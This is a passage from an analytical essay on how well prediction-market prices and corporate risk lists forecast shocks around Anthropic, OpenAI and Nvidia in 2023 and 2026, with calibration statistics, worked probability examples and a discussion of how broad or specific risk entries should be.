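|---|---|---|
| Share listing | Anthropic announces a listing before the end of 2026 | Kalshi |
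| Share listing | Anthropic lists its shares by a given day | Polymarket |
| Valuation | Anthropic's value at listing is between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion | Polymarket |
| Valuation | Anthropic's market value, in billions of dollars | Manifold |
| Change of chief executive | Sam Altman leaves as head of OpenAI before 2027 | Polymarket |
| Best model | A named company leads in AI in 2026 | Polymarket |

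The last row depends on which ranking is used, as does the investor's entry on losing the technical lead. Polymarket's traders overwhelmingly backed Anthropic, according to OnlineCasinoReports' *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026*.

### Reading a price

A contract has one price for buyers and another for sellers. On 5 November 2026, a "yes" bet on Polymarket that Anthropic would list its shares by 19 November cost 24 cents, and a "no" bet cost 78 cents. Someone who holds both bets is sure of a dollar, so paying 78 cents for "no" is equivalent to selling "yes" for 22 cents. The 23% shown on the page was the midpoint between 22 and 24.

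The gap matters more when a question has many possible answers. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* listed eight outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen. In early November the eight midpoints added up to 101%, far closer to 100% than the Tel Aviv physicians' 164%. Traders have a reason to keep the total near 100%, because they can make a certain profit if it strays too far. But buying all eight outcomes would have cost $1.14 for a certain payout of $1, and selling all eight would have brought in only 88 cents against the same payout. Traders can't profit from inconsistencies within that range, so some can persist.

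Contracts on the same event with different deadlines show when traders expect it. On 5 November, Polymarket's midpoints gave Anthropic a 9% chance of listing by 18 November, 23% by the 19th, 42% by the 20th and 68% by the end of the year. These prices imply a 14% chance of listing on 19 November, a 19% chance of listing on the 20th and a 32% chance of not listing in 2026. The shares began trading on the 19th.

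### How well prices match outcomes

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, checked the calibration of market prices with 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts, up to the end of 2025. The method, logistic recalibration, converts each price *p* into a corrected probability *p*\*:

log(*p*\* / (1 − *p*\*)) = *a* + *b* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The intercept *a* moves all the probabilities up or down. The slope *b* measures whether prices are too close to 50% or too far from it. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the prices need no correction. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so contracts on unlikely events cost too much and contracts on likely ones cost too little. Economists call this pattern the favourite-longshot bias, after the horse-race bets in which they first noticed it.

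With the intercept set to zero, the formula becomes

*p*\* = *p*ᵇ / (*p*ᵇ + (1 − *p*)ᵇ)

The table shows Le's slopes for Kalshi. A 25-cent contract with more than a month to run has odds of 25 to 75, or one-third. If it is a political contract, the slope is 1.73, so the adjusted odds are one-third to the power of 1.73, or 0.150, which is a probability of 0.150/1.150, or 13%. If it is a financial contract, the slope is 1.20 and the adjusted probability is 21%.

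| Subject | 1 to 2 days ahead | 2 days to a week | A week to a month | Over a month | A 25% price over a month ahead becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 13% |
| Sports | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 13% |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 18% |
| Crypto | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 18% |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 21% |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 26% |

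Company events are not one of the six subjects. Kalshi's finance category covers share indices, interest rates and economic indicators. On Polymarket, 42.5% of contracts fell into a leftover category that includes technology launches, and Le doesn't estimate slopes for it. When Le tried to predict one subject's slopes from the other five, the predictions were poor, so there is little reason to think that any row fits company events, even the politics row for the dismissal of a chief executive or the finance row for a share listing. Until someone measures company contracts directly, a 25% price more than a month ahead could reasonably correspond to a probability anywhere from 13% to 26%.

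The intercept adds more uncertainty. If it were −0.3 instead of zero, the finance figure would fall from 21% to 17%. Le also estimates that about half of the variation among the slopes is noise, because many trades concern the same few events. The result for politics is the best supported. Kalshi's political prices missed the actual frequencies by an average of 11.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points or less for every other subject, and Polymarket's political prices were also too close to 50%.

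### Bets on unlikely events

Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where many entries on a risk list would fall. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, included those prices in their analysis of about 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had kept the contract until the outcome was known.

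| How they averaged purchases below 10 cents | Return |
|---|---|
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% |
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.35% |
| Related contracts grouped first, then every group counts equally | +4.1% |

The first two results are the usual favourite-longshot bias, and the third is the reverse. Polymarket lists related contracts under one heading, such as a contract for each candidate in an election. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that bets on unlikely outcomes did worse under headings with many contracts. If one heading has nine unlikely outcomes, on which bets lose 20% on average, and another has one unlikely outcome, on which bets gain 50%, the average is a 13% loss over the ten contracts but a 15% gain over the two headings.

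Someone making a list of unlikely events therefore can't just lower every small price. The eight valuation ranges for Anthropic resemble the crowded headings, so the unlikely ranges probably cost too much, but a lone contract on whether a company will miss a debt payment may cost too little. The result also varies by subject. Bets on unlikely outcomes lost money in politics and crypto but made money in sports, and in technology and finance the result depended on the method of averaging. Anthropic's listing could belong to either technology or finance, since Polymarket filed the contract on its date under finance and the one on its valuation under technology.

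For a single entry, these corrections are small. If the average returns apply to a 5-cent contract, its true probability is 4.7% by the first method, 4.0% by the second and 5.2% by the third. Le's formula gives much lower probabilities for the same price more than a month before resolution: 2.8% with the finance slope and 0.6% with the politics slope. But 5 cents is at the edge of Le's data. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's averages also cover all horizons, and two-thirds of the purchases they studied were bets on cryptocurrencies. The evidence better supports lowering a distant 5-cent price to 3% or 4% than lowering it to 0.6%.

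The size of the bias is uncertain even with hundreds of millions of trades, because a few surprises have a huge effect on the average. For example, someone who paid 8 cents for a bet on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election made a 1,150% profit. The loss of 19.35% is large, but its margin of error includes zero.

Economists have proposed many causes for the bias, including misjudged probabilities and a taste for risky bets. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that traders at every level of experience lost money on unlikely bets. Traders who made such bets regularly did about as badly as those who made them occasionally, so a fixed group of careless gamblers doesn't explain the pattern.

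### Altman's departure by 2027

Polymarket's contract on Sam Altman's departure as OpenAI CEO cost about 25 cents in April 2026. Orrery's tracking page, *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before 2027?*, showed a price of 23 cents on 18 May, with a little over seven months to run. At the 11% yearly rate from the turnover counts, an average company would have about a 7% chance of changing its CEO over that period, so traders considered Altman's position about three times as risky as usual. Le's correction lowers the 23% to 11% with the politics slope and 19% with the finance slope, both still above the 7% base rate.

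The contract pays out if Altman stops serving as chief executive for any length of time, so a dismissal like the one in 2023, which the board reversed within days, would count. It also pays out as soon as anyone announces his departure, even if he won't leave for months, whereas the investor's rule requires a successor to hold the post already. If people dispute the outcome, holders of a separate digital token vote to decide it, so the price also reflects traders' guesses about that vote.

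Altman was still chief executive on 20 November, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). If the risk of his leaving were constant, a 23% chance in mid-May that he would leave by the end of the year would have fallen to about 5% by then, with six weeks left. If he stays until the end of the year, people who bet in May that he would leave will lose everything they paid, but that alone wouldn't show that 23 cents was too much.

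### Anthropic's listing

On 19 October, Kalshi's traders gave Anthropic a 75% chance of announcing a listing before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Traders Put Anthropic's 2026 IPO Announcement Odds at 75%* (2026). Solflare's *When will Anthropic officially announce an IPO?* explains that, for this series of contracts, an announcement counts if the SEC declares the company's registration statement effective, the company prices its shares, or an exchange assigns it a ticker symbol. Filing the statement, as Anthropic did a week later, isn't enough. A second contract, with a deadline of 1 November, traded near zero for much of October, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Puts Anthropic IPO Announcement Odds Near Zero Before Nov. 1* (2026). The two prices were consistent because traders expected an announcement in November or December.

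Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, so the year-end forecast came true. Traders had been less successful with other companies. Kalshi's contracts on the software companies Plaid and Deel had once traded at around 50%, and the one on Databricks had been higher. By 19 October, Plaid was at 10%, Deel at 3% and Databricks at 1%. These mistakes may have had a common cause, because the number of US listings had fallen by a third since 2025, and a weak market for new shares would have reduced all three companies' chances of listing.

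Anthropic's value was harder to forecast. In mid-October, Polymarket traders gave the company a 90% chance of being worth more than $1.5 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. In early November, they gave a 65.5% chance to a value between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion, and a 6.5% chance to one between $1.25 and $1.50 trillion. The chance of the lower range rose to 40% on 18 November and 62% the next day, according to *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%* (Duprey, 2026).

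Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, above its planned price range. It raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately at the same price to buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). They closed at $97.17, which valued it at $1.3 trillion, according to *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026).

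The share price fell by 13% between the open and the close, but the reported value fell by 35%, mostly because the two values use different share counts. A value of $2 trillion at $111.50 a share implies about 18 billion shares, while $1.3 trillion at $97 implies 13.4 billion. Duprey explains that the lower count covers only shares that people already own, while the higher one, the fully diluted count, adds shares that the company may still have to issue, for example to employees with stock options.

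The table combines three prices from the listing with both counts. The counts are approximate because they come from Duprey's estimates of $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion at the offer price.

| Share price | Existing shares (13.3 billion) | Fully diluted (18.1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $83, the offer price | $1.10 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| $111.50, the opening price | $1.48 trillion | $2.02 trillion |
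| $97.17, the closing price | $1.29 trillion | $1.76 trillion |

These values fall into five of Polymarket's ranges. Each is a defensible measure of what Anthropic was worth when it listed, so who gets paid depends on the resolution rule. Polymarket Explorer's *Anthropic IPO Closing Market Cap* gives the rule for one contract of this kind as shares outstanding multiplied by the first day's closing price, as shown on the exchange's own page if possible. Duprey reports the same calculation for the November prices. Under that rule, the winning range is $1.25 to $1.50 trillion, which traders had given a 6.5% chance two weeks earlier.

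If the rule had used fully diluted shares, the result would have been too close to the boundary between two ranges to determine from press reports. Duprey's estimate gives $1.76 trillion at the close, just inside the $1.75 to $2.00 trillion range. The smallest share count consistent with Constantin's $2 trillion gives $1.74 trillion, which falls in the range below.

Traders may therefore have forecast the share price quite well but misread the contract. Under the actual rule, the shares had to close between about $113 and $132, at least 36% above the offer price, for the value to land between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion. With fully diluted shares, the same range is $83 to $97. In early November nobody outside the company knew the offer price, and investors were talking about a value of $1.5 trillion or more. That figure seems likely to have been for fully diluted shares, in which case anyone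 who based their bets on it used a different share count from the contract's.

Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* fits this explanation. On 18 November its price was $1.739 trillion, compared with a market cap of $1.29 trillion at the next day's close. Dividing the $1.739 trillion by the fully diluted share count gives $96 a share, about a dollar below the closing price. The market tracks a futures contract on another exchange, so if that contract used fully diluted shares, the forecast was very accurate.

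Another contract, described by Polyguana, uses valuations from a private share market before the listing, then switches to the highest or lowest price during a trading day multiplied by all outstanding shares. The first day's high implied a value of at least $1.48 trillion, $190 billion more than the value at the close. An investor who uses a market price in a risk list should include the contract's rule with it.

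### Thin trading, slow money and inside knowledge

A price can depend on very few people. On 18 May the Altman contract had risen 3.5 points in 24 hours, with only $11.89 traded. Buyers and sellers were 5 cents apart, so the "23%" was the midpoint of a range from 20.5% to 25.5%. By early November the whole set of contracts on Anthropic's valuation had attracted $319,365, of which $19,467 was on the range that should win. When so little money is traded, someone can also cheaply push a price up for publicity. News reports tend to quote the percentage without the amount traded, and some outlets have an interest in the exchanges. CNBC, which reported the 75% for Anthropic, has disclosed a commercial relationship with Kalshi that includes a minority investment.

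More money doesn't necessarily improve the price. In Kalshi's political contracts, Le found that prices were worse calibrated for trades of more than 100 contracts than for trades of a single contract. The pattern was much less certain on Polymarket and did not appear in other subjects.

Long deadlines discourage people from correcting prices. Suppose a contract with a year to run costs 7 cents, and a well-informed trader is confident that the true chance is 2%. The trader can buy the opposite bet for 93 cents and expect 98 cents back, a return of 5.4%. If a savings account pays 5%, the trader has almost no reason to take the risk, and the price stays at 7 cents. Most entries on a company's risk list have horizons of a year or more. Le's average slope fits this explanation, rising from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead.

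But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's evidence is less favourable to this explanation. Polymarket lets sellers put up less cash on some groups of contracts, because only one outcome in each group can happen. If tied-up money were the main cause, losses on unlikely bets should be smaller on those contracts, but they weren't.

Insider trading can make prices more accurate. For example, a director who knows on Thursday that the board will dismiss the chief executive on Friday can buy contracts on the dismissal, which raises their price. But outsiders who expect to trade against insiders will offer worse prices or stay away, which leaves the market less liquid for the rest of the year. Insider trades are harder to trace on Polymarket than on Kalshi because Polymarket's traders use pseudonyms.

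In November 2026, a change of leadership at Nvidia, which supplies the chips for most frontier AI companies, surprised traders despite heavy betting. A personal scandal had put the job of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in doubt. Early prices suggested that he would keep it, as *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported on 9 November, but he lost it within two weeks. On the evening of 22 November, traders put the chance of his return at 11%, and hours later he was back. *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11% on Sunday* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that people had traded more than $11 million on three related contracts, and that the odds flipped within minutes of the company's announcement. The 11% price wasn't necessarily wrong, but if anyone with inside knowledge was betting that night, they hadn't bet enough for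 the price to reflect it.

### Events without a contract

Kalshi and Polymarket offered bets on Huang's future soon after the scandal became public, but by then the shock that a forecaster would have wanted to predict had already happened. People can trade on an event only after someone has thought of it and written a rule for it, so a set of prediction markets has the same gaps as any other risk list. The exchanges also choose events that people want to bet on, and a famous chief executive attracts more bets than a missed minimum payment on a computing contract.

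A contract on an outcome, like a list entry for low revenue, avoids part of this problem because it pays whatever the cause. Suppose a contract cost 12 cents and paid a dollar if Anthropic's market value was below $500 billion at the end of 2027, while the events on an investor's own list together gave an 8% chance of that outcome. The other 4 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the probability traders gave to causes missing from the list. But with a 5-cent gap between buyers' and sellers' prices, the true figure could easily be 2 points or 6, even before correcting for the favourite-longshot bias.

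## Shocks that happened and whether anyone had listed them

Exchanges opened contracts on Jensen Huang's departure only after the trouble at Nvidia had started. To see whether that is typical, a forecaster can check whether a dated public list or market included each recent shock beforehand, and at what probability. The forecaster can also check whether the expected consequence followed and whether anyone could score the forecast.

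### Altman's dismissal in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, reported that the dismissal seemed to come without warning. Altman had presented new products at the company's first developer conference the week before.

This event did have a market, a Manifold contract on Altman's position that had been open since September. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), its price held steady through October and early November, then collapsed on the day of the dismissal. The embeddable version of the price graph shows a gradual decline instead, probably because of a software bug. Anyone who judged the forecast from that version would think traders had expected the dismissal.

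The dismissal at first seemed likely to hurt fundraising and drive out senior staff, as is usually expected. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned within hours, and Microsoft, its largest investor, lost nearly $47 billion in market value that day. Most of OpenAI's employees demanded that three directors resign. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors left. OpenAI had been exploring a share sale that would value it at $80 billion to $90 billion. Its latest funding round values it at about 14 times the top of that range, so an investor who had predicted the dismissal and sold out would have missed that increase.

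Traders found Altman's return as hard to forecast as his dismissal. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023) reports that the price of a contract on his return rose from 10 cents to 55 cents within 24 hours, with large swings in between. Because Altman did return, a 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81 and a 55% forecast made a day later has one of 0.20.

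A smaller contract gave a 68% chance that Emmett Shear, whom the board had appointed to replace Altman, would be chief executive at the end of the week. The two prices add up to 123%, so they were consistent only if there was at least a 23% chance that Shear would last the week and Altman would return later.

Whether a list would have recorded a hit depends on how it defined the event. OpenAI named its technology chief, Mira Murati, interim chief executive on the Friday, so the investor's entry for a change of chief executive would have come true that day. An entry that required someone else to hold the post on 31 December would not have come true.

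### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it keep a supplier out of military systems. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Next Web describes the dispute in an October 2026 article, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

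No widely followed forecast of a designation seems to have existed before the dispute became public. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that the dispute could deter customers, but only after the designation.

In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, an article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

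The forecast "a court strikes down the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic by the end of 2026" would have been ambiguous, because people could cite the August ruling for yes and the September ruling for no. It would have needed to name the law, but few outsiders would have known in advance that two laws would be involved.

Anthropic kept growing despite the designation, and by the third quarter its revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Most of that revenue came from customers who use its models to write computer code, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO as Nvidia scandal rattles AI stocks* (2026). Many of these customers probably have nothing to do with the military. Revenue might have grown even faster without the designation, but a forecast that the dispute would halt the company's growth or stop its listing would have been wrong.

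### Nvidia's eleven days without Huang

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, during an investigation into his relationship with a woman whom US intelligence agencies suspected of spying for China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce*. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. The company said it had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident his return posed no national security risk.

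Polymarket already had a list for this type of event. Accrue's *Which CEOs will be out before 2027?* gives the same rule as Polymarket's contract on Altman, so a departure of any length between 17 November 2025 and the end of 2026 counts. The list had six names, including Apple's Tim Cook, whose contract has paid out. Struct's *Andy Jassy out as Amazon CEO before 2027?* covers another. The rule would have counted a departure of 11 days, perhaps because its writers remembered Altman's, but nobody had put Huang on the list.

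Once the scandal was public, traders priced nearly every step. The table lists only events that happened and combines figures from Grigera Naón with those on Polymarket's *Jensen Huang rejoins NVIDIA by...?*, a contract that opened the day Huang resigned.

| Date of price | Event | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Huang's exit announced by the end of 2026 | 16% | 0.71 |
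| 9 November | Huang leaves before July 2027 | 33% | 0.45 |
| 14 November | Huang back by 30 November | 5.8% | 0.89 |
| 14 November | Huang back by the end of 2027 | 31% | 0.48 |
| Before 22 November's announcement | President Trump publicly calls for his return before December | 20% | 0.64 |
| 22 November | Huang is Nvidia's next chief executive | 11% | 0.79 |

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The traders appear to have done very badly by comparison, but the six prices concern one story, so they are closer to one or two observations than to six. The low prices for a return were also reasonable given the public evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, notes that the board's chair had said days earlier that the board did not intend to bring him back.

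Traders were slow to react even when they could see the chain of events. Trump called for Huang's return on the night of Sunday 22 November, but by early Monday Huang's price had risen only from 11% to about 19%. Huang was reinstated within hours of the president's post, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026).

Jensen Huang's exit was a shock at a company that was both a supplier to Anthropic and an investor in it. *Anthropic's blockbuster IPO just got harder after Jensen Huang's dramatic exit* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Nvidia had agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its listing, and that Anthropic had committed tens of billions of dollars to secure Nvidia's chips. Anthropic also runs models on chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, so it depended less on Nvidia than some rivals did. Analysts expected Anthropic's business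 to be unaffected but worried that investors would lose confidence in AI as a whole. One venture capitalist saw an upside for Anthropic, which had clashed with Huang over regulation and chip exports to China.

The analysts were mostly right. Anthropic's listing went ahead a week after Huang resigned, and investors ordered about $500 billion of its shares, roughly eight times what was on offer. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 14% the next day and Anthropic's also fell. Nvidia was then 47.5% below its level of 6 October. On the day Huang returned, its shares were up about 34% at midday but still 30% below the October level. Either other worries had caused much of the fall, or the scandal did damage that his return could not undo.

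### Anthropic delays its own training

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the delay is meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

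No widely quoted forecast seems to have included a probability for this beforehand. The investor's five entries don't cover it either, because they are about rivals, criminals, governments, lenders and the person in charge, and none is about decisions on what to build or when.

It's too early to know the consequences of the delay. In December, the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The setback to Anthropic, which that estimate doesn't measure, could be larger if rivals use the six weeks to catch up. For an investor, the delay raises the probability that the company loses its technical lead and perhaps lowers the probability of a serious security incident. Anyone can now write an entry such as "Anthropic says by 31 January 2027 that pretraining has begun", but only Anthropic knows whether it has, so the rule for resolving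 the entry has to rely on the company's word.

### Predicted shocks that did not happen

Going back only over surprises makes forecasters look worse than they are, because it leaves out the alarms that came to nothing.

After the 2023 crisis, many people expected Altman to leave again. In April 2025, a bet that he would leave that year cost about 15 cents on Kalshi's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO this year?* Even an interim replacement would have counted. Altman stayed, which gives a 15% forecast a Brier score of 0.02. The price was above the usual annual turnover rate of 11%, even though more than a quarter of the year had passed, but one outcome can't show that it was too high.

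Potential investors also doubted that Anthropic could list in November 2026, according to *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026), a Reuters report that BNN Bloomberg carried on 6 November. Polymarket's prices the day before implied a 58% chance that the company would not list by 20 November. On 11 November, Basu and Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *The AI industry's week from hell* that the industry could "scarcely afford another setback". Huang resigned the next day, but Anthropic's shares still began trading on 19 November. A forecaster who had adopted Polymarket's 58% would have had a Brier score of 0.34 on this question.

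The AI crash that Transformer called highly likely in 2026 is harder to classify. By 20 November the Nasdaq Composite had fallen 17.9% from its 6 October level, and the S&P 500 had fallen 11.6%. This would not yet count as a crash under a rule requiring a 20% fall in the Nasdaq from that date, but it easily would under a rule based on Nvidia's shares. Transformer's prediction covered a "deflating" bubble as well as a bursting one, so there is already a good case that it came true.

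### What the lists missed

Forecasters knew about most of these dangers as general types, such as boards dismissing chief executives and governments quarreling with companies. They didn't know the particular form each would take, which often decides whether an event counts under an entry. Both of 2026's government shocks fit the name of the investor's entry for hostile government action, but neither might have met its terms. The entry requires at least 30 days of restricted sales, and the Commerce Department's export-control order on Claude Fable 5 ended too soon to qualify. The Pentagon's designation lasted long enough, but careful judges could disagree about whether it restricted sales of a model or only the choices of one customer.

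Three of the four main cases also began with a company's own decision. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic insisted on limits to military use, and Anthropic delayed its training run. People listing risks tend to focus on events outside the company, much as people doing premortems blame outside causes. It would help to go through the decisions that a company's directors and executives could make in the next year, starting with those that its published policies already commit it to consider.

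Risk lists do include suppliers, but the listed risk is usually that a contract ends or chips arrive late. Huang's resignation affected Anthropic through share prices and doubts about the wider AI boom, and analysts could not point to any interrupted deliveries. An analyst could have identified this risk by asking whose bad news, besides the company's own, would make investors less willing to buy Anthropic's shares.

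The lists also accounted poorly for recovery. Altman returned within a week, Huang after 11 days, and Claude Fable 5 within a month. Putting a single loss beside each event implies that the damage is permanent. Someone who sold Nvidia's shares at the end of Friday 20 November, after the 14% fall, missed a rebound to about 15% above Thursday's close by midday on Monday. Giving each entry two rules would fix this, one for whether the event happens and one for whether it still holds after, say, 90 days. A lender who can demand repayment tomorrow cares about the probability that the event happens, while a long-term shareholder cares more about the probability that it lasts.

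Reversals need their own probabilities because a dismissal depends on what the board knows, while a return depends on how much power employees, investors and politicians have over the board. In both 2023 and 2026, powerful supporters of the chief executive had strong reasons to want him back. By 14 November 2026, traders gave Huang a 5.8% chance of returning that month, so they seem to have given Altman's case very little weight. But one precedent is weak evidence, and most chief executives who are forced out never return.

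### How far a few cases can go

Of the four main shocks, only Altman's dismissal clearly had a dated forecast before the trouble became public. The four aren't a random sample, because famous surprises are easier to remember than events that someone had quietly predicted. The contract on Cook's departure shows that lists do catch some events. Even if the four were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of all shocks with a dated advance forecast would run from about 1% to 81%.

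A search for old forecasts can miss some, since somebody may have predicted the Pentagon's designation on a blog that few people read. Hindsight can also make a vague warning look like a forecast. CBS News lists a story about a short-seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls) who had warned of Huang's ties to the suspected spy. The warning was about the right subject, but a forecaster would still have had to judge whether Huang would lose his job over those ties, and when.

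The quick recoveries may also be misleading. People study the crises at OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia partly because all three companies are still prominent. A company that lost its chief executive, ran out of money and closed before reaching the frontier wouldn't be among the cases.

### Whether broader entries would have helped

A defender of risk lists could argue that the missing entries were too narrow, and that a row for "conflict with government" would have covered most of what happened. The table shows whether that holds for the four main cases and the June export-control order.

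| Shock | Covered by "conflict with government"? | A specific entry that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal | No | OpenAI's board removes its chief executive, even for a day |
| Pentagon designation | Yes | The Pentagon designates a US AI company a supply-chain risk |
| Export-control order | Yes | The Commerce Department restricts a model already on sale |
| Huang's resignation | Doubtful: the suspicions of US intelligence concerned Huang's relationship, not Anthropic | Nvidia's chief executive leaves |
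| Training delay | No | Anthropic postpones a major training run by a month or more |

The row covers two of the five shocks. The defender could cover the other three by adding broad rows for leadership trouble, supplier trouble and changes of plan, but a reader would learn very little from rows this broad, because the probability of each would approach 100%. For example, large AI companies have some conflict with a government almost every year, if a hearing or a fine counts.

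Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an investor expects three kinds of conflict in 2027 and treats them as independent.

| Event | Probability | Loss of value if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine dispute, such as a fine or a hearing | 85% | 0.2% | 0.17% |
| Exclusion from military contracts | 10% | 3% | 0.30% |
| Order restricting sales for 30 days or more | 15% | 15% | 2.25% |
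| All three merged into "conflict with government" | 88.5% | 3.1% on average | 2.72% |

The merged row has the correct expected loss, but it looks like a near-certain but minor loss. It hides the 15% chance of losing 15% of the company's value, which accounts for most of the danger. A defence contractor that uses Claude needs the probability of the military exclusion, and a hospital that uses it needs the probability of the sales order, but neither can work out its figure from the merged row.

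Scoring makes the problem worse. If the probabilities are right, a forecaster can expect a Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.10 on the merged row and 0.13 on the sales order. Forecasters who want a good score, or want to claim afterwards to have predicted the event, therefore have a reason to write the broad entry, although the specific one is more useful.

Broad entries suit some decisions. A firm considering a second AI supplier needs to know only how likely the first one's service is to stop for longer than the firm can cope with, whatever the reason. An entry for such an outage can cover every cause and still be easy to score, because it defines the result exactly.

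The opposite mistake is to list too many specific entries. In a Manifold market on why the board had fired Altman, users could add their own answers. Astral Codex Ten describes the result as "a free-for-all that told us nothing", with separate answers for being dishonest and being manipulative. The market's creator promised to count every true answer, which rewarded vague ones, but disqualified an answer that used the board's own phrase about candour. Astral Codex Ten prefers a few mutually exclusive answers plus "Other", but warns that if the story changes, every plausible answer may fall under "Other" and make the market worthless.

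A company's risk list can include both broad and specific risks. The investor could keep a broad row for government action, list the sales order and the military exclusion beneath it, and add an entry for any other official act that costs the company at least 2% of its yearly revenue. The experiments on unpacking suggest that splitting the row may raise the total probability, so the investor should estimate the broad row separately and compare that estimate with the total.

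The leftover entry would cover a new kind of government action even if nobody had imagined it, but its 2% threshold would be hard to check. When a company's revenue grows twelvefold in a year, as Anthropic's did, the judges can't tell from its accounts whether a dispute cost it 2%, so they would have to rely on what the company says about lost customers.
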